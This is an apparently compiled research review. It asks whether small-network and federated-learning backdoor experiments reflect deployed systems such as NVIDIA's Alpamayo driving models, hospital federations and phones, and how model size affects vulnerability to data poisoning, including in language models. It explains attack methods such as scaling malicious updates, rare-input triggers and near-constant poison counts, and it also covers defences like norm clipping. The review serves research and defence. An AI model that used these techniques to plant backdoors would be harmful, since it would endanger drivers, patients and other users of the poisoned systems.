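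NVIDIA's Alpamayo family includes both large teacher models and a smaller model for the car. When NVIDIA released the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1, it said the family's models serve as teachers "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in June, is also a teacher and has 32 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model for the car, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has a 2-billion-parameter backbone and runs in real time on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's car computer. To save computation, it writes out its reasoning only when the situation requires it.

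A teacher model can sometimes drive a car itself. NVIDIA's researchers put *Alpamayo-R1* in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. They measured a response time of 99 milliseconds, but on a workstation graphics card, so the figure does not show that an ordinary car's computer would be fast enough. *FlashDrive* (2026) describes software that cuts the response time of Alpamayo 1 from 704 to 155 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, this shortens the distance the car travels before the model responds from 9.8 metres to 2.2 metres.

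Alpamayo's image encoder alone is far larger than a small network. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the full model has 11.08 billion parameters, which take up about 22 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The image encoder has 576 million, which is 5% of the total but almost 350 times as many as the whole digit classifier. Generating text takes up 78.5% of the running time.

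The design differs too. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the three central parts of Alpamayo 1 are all transformers. Each layer of a transformer can combine information from many patches of the image, however far apart they are. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network needs many layers to combine distant parts of the image. A finding about which filters respond to a trigger has no direct equivalent in a transformer.

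AutoConnectedCar's *NVIDIA Autonomous News* reports that PlusAI is compressing a 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo model to 0.5 billion parameters for use in trucks. Even the compressed model would have 300 times as many parameters as the digit classifier.

It is less clear how large a model DeepRoute.ai, a Chinese supplier of driving systems, runs in cars. *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), the company's announcement, describes a 40-billion-parameter model that drives in real time, analyses driving data and evaluates driving quality. It does not specify whether all 40 billion parameters run on the car's own chip. According to Gasgoo's *Small Models 'Dead', Physical AI Rises?*, the company's chief executive, Zhou Guang, thinks small driving models have reached their limit. But Gasgoo also reports that systems based on the large model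 run on car computers rated from 100 to more than 1,000 trillion operations per second.

A rough calculation suggests that the weaker computers run a smaller model. A 40-billion-parameter model needs about 80 billion operations for each token, the unit in which it processes text and images. If the camera images take up 1,000 tokens, processing them takes 80 trillion operations. The weakest computer, at its full rated speed, would need 0.8 seconds for this before the model produced any output. It could run the full model only if the model used a small fraction of its parameters at a time. The strongest computers would need less than 0.08 seconds, so speed alone does not rule out the full model on them.

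Companies rarely publish the size of the models in cars already on sale. 车东西's *2026高通汽车峰会* (2026) names two Qualcomm chips that run DeepRoute.ai's production systems, and *DeepRoute.ai CEO Maxwell Zhou* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 cars have the company's city driving system, but neither gives a parameter count.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) also suggests that a driving model does not have to be huge. Its research model has 68 million parameters and uses only a front camera, the car's speed and optional points along the route, yet it outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's driving simulator. This weakens Zhou's argument, although a simulator cannot show how the model would perform on real roads. The model is still about 40 times the size of the digit classifier.

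### How the sizes compare

The table gives the memory each model needs for its parameters at 16 bits. Training would take more.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Task | Where this version runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Brunschwiler's network | 47,000 | 0.09 MB | Recognise digits | Raspberry Pi 4, in a 2019 experiment |
| Narrow MobileNet from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark | about 220,000 | 0.4 MB | Tell whether a person is in the picture | Microcontrollers |
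| PULP-DroNet | about 320,000 | 0.6 MB | Steer and estimate the chance of a collision | A 27-gram research drone |
| Federated averaging digit classifier | 1.66 million | 3.3 MB | Recognise digits | Simulated clients |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 7 MB | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | Phones |
| CheXNet | 7 million | 14 MB | Find 14 conditions in X-rays | Ordinary computers |
| YOLOv8m | 25.9 million | 52 MB | Find and label objects | Simulated cars, in Ma and colleagues' study |
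| KE:SAI's driving model | 68 million | 136 MB | Plan a path | Driving simulators |
| PlusAI's compressed model | 0.5 billion | 1 GB | Reason about driving | Intended for trucks, in development |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2 billion (backbone) | 4 GB | Plan a path and explain it | Designed for the car |
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion (11.08 in the full count) | 22 GB | Plan a path and explain it | Mainly trains smaller models |
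| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 billion | 64 GB | Plan, explain and label data | Trains smaller models |
| DeepRoute.ai's foundation model | 40 billion | 80 GB | Drive, analyse and judge driving | Unclear |
| DeepRoute.ai's production systems | Not published | Unknown | Drive with a person supervising | Cars on sale |

The digit classifier is larger than the networks for microcontrollers and nano-drones, and about half the size of MobileNetV2. ResNet18, with 11 million parameters, is between CheXNet and YOLOv8m in size. The smallest model in the table that a company intends to use in a vehicle has about 45 times as many parameters as ResNet18.

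### What the model has to produce

Small convolutional networks most closely resemble the models that microcontrollers use to sort small images into a few classes. Those models are also tiny classifiers, so an attacker's goal is easy to define as a wrong label. Researchers should still use the network design that the device runs and round the weights as the device would. PULP-DroNet, a drone model, is similar in size but estimates a steering angle, so an attacker would want the drone to turn the wrong way.

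Small networks partly resemble the image models used on phones and for X-rays. The task is often still classification and the parameter counts are similar, but the deployed networks are deeper and take in larger images. ResNet18 or MobileNetV2 would be a better proxy than the digit classifier, and both are small enough for repeated experiments. Small convolutional networks do not resemble the language models that phones now run.

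A car's object detector is less like a small classifier, even when it is a convolutional network. For each image, it makes thousands of predictions, each with a location and a label. An attacker could make it miss a pedestrian, detect one that isn't there or put one in the wrong place. A classifier has no equivalent of missing an object or misplacing it.

Small networks barely resemble vision-language-action models in size, design or output. Alpamayo 1 plans a path of 64 points, so the researcher must decide how far the path has to stray before an attack counts as a success. The model may also rely on information outside the picture. KE:SAI warns that driving models tend to keep to their current speed instead of reacting to the scene, because that predicts human driving well. Such a model might respond less to a visual trigger, and a digit classifier could not show this effect because its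 only input is the picture.

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about cars can use KE:SAI, which is larger than a digit classifier but smaller than a 10-billion-parameter model. Its data, code and training recipe are public, and the full training takes less than a day on one machine with eight H100 chips. A few dozen runs would be affordable, and that would be enough to check the main findings from a small network on a model that plans a path.

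## Do federated experiments resemble federated training in production?

Federated experiments mostly don't resemble production training. They usually have few clients and let an attacker control a large share of them in every round, whereas in training across millions of phones the same attacker would take part only occasionally. Groups of hospitals or data centres are closer to the experiments in size, but an attacker would have to break into them differently. An experiment can therefore use a network of the right size for a device and still give a wrong estimate of the risk.

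### How often an attacker gets a turn

Suppose an attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of all clients, and the server picks $m$ clients at random for each round. On average, $\varepsilon m$ of them are malicious. Herath and colleagues' hair-colour experiment had ten clients, two of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. Compare an attacker who controls 0.01% of a large population of phones, from which the server picks 100 per round:

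$$0.2 \times 10 = 2 \qquad\qquad 0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$$

The first attacker has two clients in every round, while the second has, on average, one client in every hundred rounds. Over the experiment's 200 rounds, the first sends 400 of the 2,000 updates and the second sends about 2 of 20,000, with a 14% chance ($0.9999^{20{,}000}$) of sending none. If clients have equal amounts of data, the two malicious clients in the experiment together have a fifth of the weight in every round, while a malicious phone has a hundredth of the weight in a round it joins.

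*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 10 million phones or more as a realistic population. An attacker would need 1,000 phones to control 0.01% of 10 million, and 2 million to match the experiment's 20%. When more phones take part in each round, malicious phones are selected more often, but each has less weight. With 0.01% of phones malicious and 1,000 phones per round, a malicious phone is selected about once every ten rounds and has a thousandth of the weight in that round.

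Many simulations are too small to include such an attacker. A common set-up has 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, as in McMahan and colleagues' original digit experiments and Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Even a single attacker is then 1% of the population, a hundred times the share in the phone example. Adding clients doesn't solve this if the attacker's share stays the same. Dao and colleagues' tweet-sentiment experiment has 660,120 clients, but they assume that the attacker controls 10% of them, or about 66,000.

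Experiments also often fix the schedule on which malicious clients take part. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the server picked ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round. The chance that the server would pick one particular client five rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000.

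Real servers also drop clients that train or upload too slowly to meet a deadline, so if an attack needs a lot of extra computation, its updates may be left out of the average. IBA, the strongest attack in Dao and colleagues' comparison, has malicious clients keep training their trigger until it works well enough on their own data. Dao and colleagues call this unrealistic because it could delay the whole round.

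### Can one client plant a backdoor?

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can dominate a plain average of updates by scaling up its own. A single malicious client in a single round gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a backdoor with 100% success. The trigger could be a natural feature, such as a racing stripe on a car, so the attacker did not have to alter any test images. In a next-word prediction system, 8 malicious participants out of 80,000 achieved 50% success, while attackers who changed only their training data needed 400 participants to do the same.

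Those 8 participants are 0.01% of the population, so a tiny share can be enough if nothing limits the size of an update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, prevented the server from inspecting them individually. But five of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed do not list secure aggregation among their features, and without it a server could notice an unusually large update.

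Sun and colleagues tested a simple limit on size, called norm clipping. The server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) and shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_k' = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}$$

"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" trained a network with two convolutional layers on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the network to classify 7s in certain people's handwriting as 1s. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the attacker's share of clients. The attack worked much better with one malicious client per round (3.3% of clients) than with one every ten rounds (0.33%), and it weakened as the share fell below 1%.

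In this experiment, norm clipping with a limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. It worked well because honest updates were short. In most rounds, 90% of them had a length below 2, so the limit left them almost unchanged. The attacker had to multiply its update by about 30 to cancel the averaging, so the update could have a length of only 0.1 before multiplication. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but worked better when the server also added a little random noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the experiment and found that the backdoor worked 88% of the time without a defence and 16% with a limit of 5 plus noise.

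Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labelled 7s in the same handwriting, so honest training kept correcting the error. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* with an attack that avoids this correction by using rare but natural inputs. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. Few honest clients would have such pictures, so their updates would do little to remove the backdoor. In the stronger versions, the malicious client also kept its model close to the global one during training to stay within the server's limit.

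The attack worked on images and text when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. It weakened when honest clients held half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, but was still fairly strong. The version that changed only the training data got past norm clipping but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, two robust aggregation rules that favour updates close to the others.

The two results are compatible, since Sun and colleagues showed that clipping protects inputs that honest clients also have, while Wang and colleagues showed that it can leave rare inputs exposed. But a share of 0.5% is still 50 times the share in the phone example. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks as infrequent as one in every hundred rounds, and report that the backdoor still took hold if training continued long enough. That frequency matches the phone example, but most of their tasks had ten clients per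 round, so each malicious update had ten times the weight it would have among 100.

### Why an often-cited reassurance does not cover backdoors

The most reassuring figures come from *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), in which Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning rather than backdoors. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model less accurate on every kind of input. They argue that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.01% of clients for model poisoning, which requires breaking into devices, and 0.1% for data poisoning. Earlier papers on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones.

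The table shows the reported accuracy with plain averaging and no robust aggregation. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, divided here among 34,000 clients, of which 50 participate in each round. Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
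| Purchase | 85.4% | 76.4% | 85.3% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the paper's introduction and results section differ. The introduction gives a loss of 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, while the results section gives about 2 and 5. With norm clipping or other robust aggregation, the loss was at most about 1 point on all three datasets.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the damage by the best accuracy that the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their model-poisoning attacker multiplied its update by an enormous number, so its first turn ended all useful learning. On FEMNIST, a turn would come about once in 200 rounds ($1/(0.0001 \times 50)$), and training lasted 500. The score for this attack therefore probably reflects how much the model had learned before the attacker's first turn. That is a reasonable measure for an untargeted attack,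 because a company would notice the collapse and could go back to an earlier copy of the model. It is less suitable for a backdoor, because nobody would notice a successful one or know which copy to go back to.

Backdoors are also easier to plant. An untargeted attacker has to outweigh honest clients on the ordinary inputs they all train on, while a backdoor attacker needs to change the model only on inputs that honest clients rarely or never have. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that just changing the labels of some training data can plant a backdoor even when the server uses leading defences, whereas the same method fails as an untargeted attack even without a defence.

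Their 0.01% limit is also more convincing for a very large app than for a small one. They put the price of a phone that an attacker could modify at about $25. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, but 0.01% of 10 million would cost only $25,000. The attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed, which may well cost more than the phones.

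### Backdoors at realistic attack rates

Later research has tested backdoors with fewer opportunities to attack. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, assumed a server with norm clipping and an attacker who gets turns at random. The attacker uses its own data to simulate what honest clients will do in the next few rounds, then chooses an update whose backdoor should survive those rounds. In one test, the attacker had 100 turns in the first 500 rounds and none after that, so 100 of the 20,000 updates were malicious. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attack that did not plan ahead. The method did not break other defences.

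Chen and colleagues repeated several published attacks with randomly chosen clients, uneven data, and phones that differed in speed and connection. Some attacks that had looked consistently strong became ineffective or noticeably reduced clean accuracy. Results also varied more between datasets and from round to round. They conclude that idealised experiments often overstate the risk, and that the attack success rate (ASR) in the final round is not enough to judge an attack. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about a different kind of federated learning, in which organisations hold different information about the same people.

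The next table compares how often the attacker took part in these experiments. For experiments that selected clients at random, the figure is the average expected from the attacker's share of clients.

| Experiment | Attack | Model's input | Malicious updates per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herath and colleagues, hair colour | Backdoor | Images | 2,000 |
| Dao and colleagues | Backdoor | Images and text | 1,000 |
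| Sun and colleagues | Backdoor | Images | 333 or 33 |
| Wang and colleagues, lowest effective share | Backdoor | Images and text | 50 to 100 |
| Wen and colleagues, test described above | Backdoor | Images or text | 50 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | Untargeted | Images and shopping records | 10 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | Untargeted | Images and shopping records | 1 |
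| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | Backdoor | Text | 1 |

The only backdoor result at one malicious update per 10,000 is for a text model on a server that did not limit the size of updates. None of these experiments tested an image model at that rate with norm clipping. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor with a rare trigger might still get in slowly, but testing this would take thousands of simulated clients and a very long training run. A small network would suit such a test because it needs less compute.

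It is also unclear how many companies use norm clipping. Wen and colleagues describe it as widely adopted in industry. But according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, real applications use only plain averaging, and seven of the nine industry platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey list no protection against poisoning. Differential privacy, a method for hiding what any one person contributed, may explain part of the disagreement because it usually starts by clipping updates. Seven of the nine platforms support it, but companies using them may not have turned it on.

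### NVIDIA's driving platform

At least one company trains perception models for cars with federated learning, but its system differs greatly from the experiments. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a platform with only two clients, both large training systems with driving data from different countries. A server in Japan connects them. NVIDIA built the platform because privacy laws restrict moving the data across borders, and because a separate model for each country would need separate approvals.

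The platform had been in production for more than a year and had trained and released a dozen models, most of them at least as good as models trained on one country's data. One model detects traffic lights, signs and crosswalks, and another uses radar to predict obstacles. NVIDIA mentions a 200-megabyte model, which would have about 50 million parameters at 32 bits each, about 30 times as many as the digit classifier. A training run can last days or weeks.

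Neither client has the limits on memory, power and upload speed that researchers cite as reasons for choosing small networks. NVIDIA contrasts the platform, where a few clients each have a great deal of data, with phones and healthcare, where many clients each have a little.

The usual picture of the attacker doesn't fit either. There is no crowd of anonymous devices to hide in and no random selection. There is also no average. The platform uses cyclic weight transfer, in which the clients take turns and each continues training the model that the other has just updated. If client $k$ has the turn in round $t$, the new model is simply the one it returns:

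$$w_{t+1} = w_{t+1}^{k}$$

A malicious client would not need to scale up its update, because the update is not averaged with others. Robust aggregation rules that compare clients' updates within a round would have nothing to compare. But the honest client trains the whole model on clean data in the next turn, which might weaken the backdoor. The order of turns could therefore matter a great deal, because no clean training follows if the malicious client goes last.

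An attacker would probably need an insider, a break-in at a data centre, or a way to tamper with the driving data before training, perhaps through a company that labels it. Such an attack is closer to ordinary data poisoning than to an attack through a hacked phone. To study it, researchers could simulate two clients with large datasets, poison one client's data, and measure the attack success rate after each turn. Simulating 100 clients and averaging their updates would not test this kind of attack.

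### Hospitals and cars in 2025 and 2026

Groups of hospitals are the closest match for the small simulated federations. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, a list of projects that use its federated learning software, includes the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of cancer centres that train models together and exchange only the weights. It also describes a centre for medical AI that Taiwan's health ministry announced in January 2026. The centre had completed a proof of concept with 16 major hospitals and planned to expand to 100 regional hospitals and eventually every hospital in Taiwan.

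If all 16 hospitals took part in every round with equal weight, one malicious hospital would send 6.25% of the updates. With 100 hospitals, it would send 1%. Many backdoor experiments use similar rates, so an experiment with 10 or 20 clients can reasonably model what happens once an attacker controls a hospital's system.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical among organisations, because contracts bind them, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would risk prosecution. They also found that data poisoning had no effect in simulations with 50 organisations, but that poisoning was untargeted. A hospital that trained on mislabelled scans from an outside supplier could pass on a backdoor without anyone breaking into its computers.

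There is much less evidence of training on the cars themselves. NVIDIA states in its list that manufacturers and research teams use federated learning across vehicle fleets and test facilities, but it doesn't name a company or model, or say how many cars are involved. Cherukuri et al. and Ma et al. only simulated their cars, so a fleet that jointly trains its own perception model is still mainly a proposal.

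Phones take part in federated learning, but the best-known examples don't involve images. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite Gboard, which predicts the next word, and Apple's Siri, which recognises speech. Researchers who justify a small image classifier by pointing to federated learning on phones are therefore combining a real training method with a task these examples don't include.

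## Are larger networks easier or harder to backdoor?

Larger networks are usually easier to backdoor when the attacker can poison only a few training examples. When many examples are poisoned, small and large networks both learn simple triggers well, so size matters much less. Most of the evidence is imperfect because something else changed along with size, such as the task or the network's design, and a few results suggest the opposite.

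### Image models with 1 to 30 million parameters

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) provides one of the clearest tests. Carlini and Terzis attacked models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from captioned web images instead of a fixed set of labels. Such a model has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together. To classify a photograph, the model picks the description, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

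The attacker puts a small checkerboard patch on a variety of images and pairs them with captions about the target class, such as basketball. Poisoning 300 of 3 million images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%. But measuring the ASR reliably took 32 trained models per setting, and three settings used nearly 10,000 hours of graphics-card time. To compare model sizes, Carlini and Terzis therefore used a steadier measure that needs fewer models, the backdoor z-score:

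$$z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus b),\, f(v \oplus b)\rangle \;-\; \operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u),\, f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{sd}\,\langle f(u),\, f(v)\rangle}$$

Here $f$ is the image network, $u$ and $v$ are random images, $\oplus\, b$ means adding the patch, and the angle brackets measure how similar two embeddings are. If the backdoor works, any two images with the patch have similar embeddings, whatever they show. In one backdoored model, ordinary pairs had an average similarity of about 0.1 and pairs with the patch had 0.78, which was five standard deviations higher. (The printed formula divides by the variance, but that would give a score of about 37, so the reported scores must use the standard deviation.)

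Carlini and Terzis trained eight models of each size. They never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Someone who trained only one 5-million-parameter model could have concluded, depending on luck, that models of that size were immune or fully vulnerable.

The larger models were also more accurate, so the smallest may have missed the backdoor because it learned everything less well. The z-scores may not be comparable across sizes either, because each is divided by the spread of that model's own similarities, which may differ between sizes. They also measure how close together triggered images end up, not whether the model gives them the attacker's label.

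One million parameters is not a general threshold either, since Gu and colleagues backdoored the 281,034-parameter digit classifier in *BadNets* with an attack success rate above 99%. They poisoned 10% of an easy dataset, while Carlini and Terzis poisoned at most 0.05% of a dataset that is much harder to learn, their full set of 3 million captioned images.

### The same network, thinner and wider

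Wang and colleagues came closer to changing size alone. Their federated CIFAR-10 experiment, with the mislabelled Southwest Airlines planes, used VGG-9, which has eight convolutional layers and one dense layer. Its layer sizes imply 9.2 million parameters. They also tried a thin version with half as many filters in every convolutional layer, and a wide version with more. Halving the filters cuts the parameters to about 2.3 million, a quarter as many, because it halves both the input and output maps of each layer.

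The backdoor was harder to insert in the thin network than in the wide one. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a text model that classifies tweets as positive or negative. They tried layer widths of 25, 50, 100 and 200 units, and the backdoor was easy to insert at 100 and above but harder below that.

The smaller models were also worse at their ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues treat this as a drawback of using a small network as a defence, but it also complicates the comparison, as it did for contrastive models. Their backdoor was also unusual because it used no added patch. The network instead had to learn an exception for planes with a particular paint scheme, which may take more capacity than detecting a bright square.

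### When more poison closes the gap

Cinà and colleagues compared two common networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, using the same trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Both networks had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, and were then fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. With ten classes, ResNet50 has about 24 million parameters, roughly twice as many as ResNet18.

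| Images poisoned | Passes over the data | ASR, ResNet18 | ASR, ResNet50 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 30.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 28.1 |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 6.4 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 6.2 |

The larger network was more vulnerable in every row, but tripling the amount of poisoned data removed most of the difference. Longer training also raised the ASR on ResNet18 by 11 points at the lower poisoning rate.

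The attacker in this experiment wanted each class labelled as the next one, so the network had to recognise the object as well as the trigger. ResNet50 was better at recognising objects, but its lead of about two points is too small to explain a gap of 30 points. Its size, greater depth, different building blocks and earlier training could all have contributed.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) saw the gap close in a similar way in *Regula Sub-rosa*. Their attacker releases a "teacher" model for other people to adapt. The target is a class that the teacher doesn't recognise yet, such as a particular politician's face. The attacker uses images of the target to adjust the teacher so that the trigger produces the same internal features as that face. The backdoor starts working when somebody retrains the last layers to recognise the politician. Yao and colleagues tested four tasks, first with 3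 to 50 images of the target and then with only one.

| Task | Layers in the network | ASR, one target image | ASR, several target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 46.6% | 96.6% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 70.1% | 100% |
| Irises | 16 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Faces | 16 | 92.4% | 100% |

Yao and colleagues believe that having only one image hurt the digit attack most because its network was smaller, and larger models have more freedom to adjust their features. But the task changed along with the network. The iris and face attacks both started from VGG-Face, a network with about 145 million parameters, and their success rates still differed by almost 14 percentage points. Part of the gap between digits and faces could therefore come from the tasks. For example, one handwritten 7 may look little like other people's 7s, while one photograph of a face shows much of what identifies that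 person.

### AlexNet has plenty of parameters and still resists

Abad and colleagues found VGG-19 the easiest of their four networks to backdoor in most cases, and AlexNet the hardest on all three datasets. They conclude that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable because they can store more patterns, even from a small part of the data. VGG-19 is the largest of the four, with about 144 million parameters. But AlexNet has about 61 million, roughly as many as ResNet-152 and nine times GoogLeNet's 6.6 million. If the number of parameters determined vulnerability, GoogLeNet should have been the hardest to backdoor.

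The result is stranger if we count only the parameters that changed during training. Abad and colleagues retrained all three of AlexNet's dense layers, which have about 54.6 million parameters in a ten-class task. They retrained only the last layer and the batch normalisation of VGG-19, about 52,000 parameters. AlexNet learned the backdoor less well even though it had about a thousand times as many trainable parameters.

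Abad and colleagues accept that capacity cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect that dropout, which switches off random units during training, also plays a part because AlexNet applies it at a different point from VGG-19, but they say they are not certain. The choice of retrained layers may also matter. VGG-19 has batch normalisation after every convolution, so retraining it could make the early layers more sensitive to the trigger. AlexNet's convolutional layers stayed fixed and may have passed on too little information about a small square trigger. This would fit AlexNet's results on MNIST, where the ASR was around 10% for triggers 4% or 6% of the image's width but reached 80% in some settings at 8%.

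These experiments don't support the claim that networks with more parameters are generally more vulnerable. As in the ResNet comparison, the gap narrowed when the poisoning rate rose, and GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 became about as vulnerable as VGG-19.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that did worse on a larger network. The attacker poisons no training data, but inserts the backdoor when a finished network is compressed, by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.8% on ResNet18 to 70.8% on ResNet34, which has about 21 million parameters and almost twice as many layers. The ASR rose when the attack controlled the rounding of slightly more weights, so the deeper network seems to have needed different attack settings. The result may not apply to attacks that poison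 training data.

### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Larger models usually train on more data, which could dilute the poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping 300 poisoned images and varying the size of the dataset. The attack worked equally well with 50,000 training images and with 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned images, it remained effective until the dataset reached about a million images and then weakened. The attack seems to need a minimum number of poisoned images, above which the amount of clean data hardly matters.

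Size also seems to make little difference in much larger language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the poisoned share was 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Larger models could have been easier to backdoor, with the extra clean text offsetting that effect. But the attack worked about as well when Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the text for the two smaller models, which suggests that neither size nor the amount of text mattered much.

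The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor is unlikely to stay constant for every kind of trigger. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), which used a trigger with several parts, models with 13 and 30 billion parameters needed a larger share of poisoned examples in fine-tuning than a 7-billion-parameter model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that work only when several pieces of text appear together. With nine pieces, some training runs failed even with 10,000 poisoned examples, and with ten, most failed.

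These results make it plausible that a very large vision model needs no more poisoned images than a medium-sized one. Both kinds of model are trained by gradient descent, and contrastive image models also needed a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples. But a phrase is identical every time, while a sticker on a stop sign looks different depending on distance, angle and light, so a vision model may need more examples to recognise it. The smallest language model had 600 times as many parameters as the 1-million-parameter image model that Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor, so we can't tell from the language experiments whether very small models resist backdoors.

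### Spare capacity

Larger networks may be easier to backdoor because they have capacity left over after learning their real task. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel of an image $x$ by a weight, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total, $w \cdot x$.

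Suppose one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every clean image. Its weight then has no effect on any clean prediction, so the attacker is free to use it. Let $\eta$ be a trigger that brightens only that pixel, and add $c$ times $\eta$ to the weights:

$$(w + c\,\eta)\cdot x = w \cdot x$$

$$(w + c\,\eta)\cdot(x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta + c\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2$$

The first line shows that clean images get the same score as before. In the second, a large enough $c$ makes the total positive whatever the image shows, so every triggered image gets the attacker's label. Ordinary training will find such weights if the data includes enough poisoned examples.

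Manoj and Blum call the available room "memorization capacity". Roughly, it is the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labeling every ordinary input correctly. In their framework, a backdoor is possible if and only if this number is at least one. The number depends on the data as well as the classifier, so a small network on an easy task may have more room than a large network on a hard one. This could explain why Gu and colleagues' tiny digit classifier was so easy to backdoor.

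The theory also fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, because under the theory the attack still works when that share is tiny. But it does not explain why a larger network would need fewer poisoned examples. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success rises with the complexity of the classifier. An attacker may need far fewer than that, so the theorem doesn't show that larger networks are harder to backdoor either.

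### An easy shortcut

A trigger may also succeed because it is much easier to learn than the real task. A yellow square used as a trigger looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label, whereas recognising a truck requires combining many features that change from picture to picture. If training favours simple patterns, even a small network should learn the square quickly, and extra capacity should make little difference.

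*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses this process in a model with a single artificial neuron. It asks how strong a trigger has to be, $\alpha$, when a fraction $\pi$ of the training data is poisoned:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{ with fixed features} \qquad\qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{ with learned features}$$

If the poisoned fraction becomes 10,000 times smaller, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger when the neuron's features are fixed, but only 10 times stronger when the neuron can learn new ones, because the poisoned examples turn it into a trigger detector. The paper offers this as a reason why large models don't need more poison as their datasets grow. However, the trigger still has to get somewhat stronger, and a one-neuron model can't show what happens when a network becomes wider.

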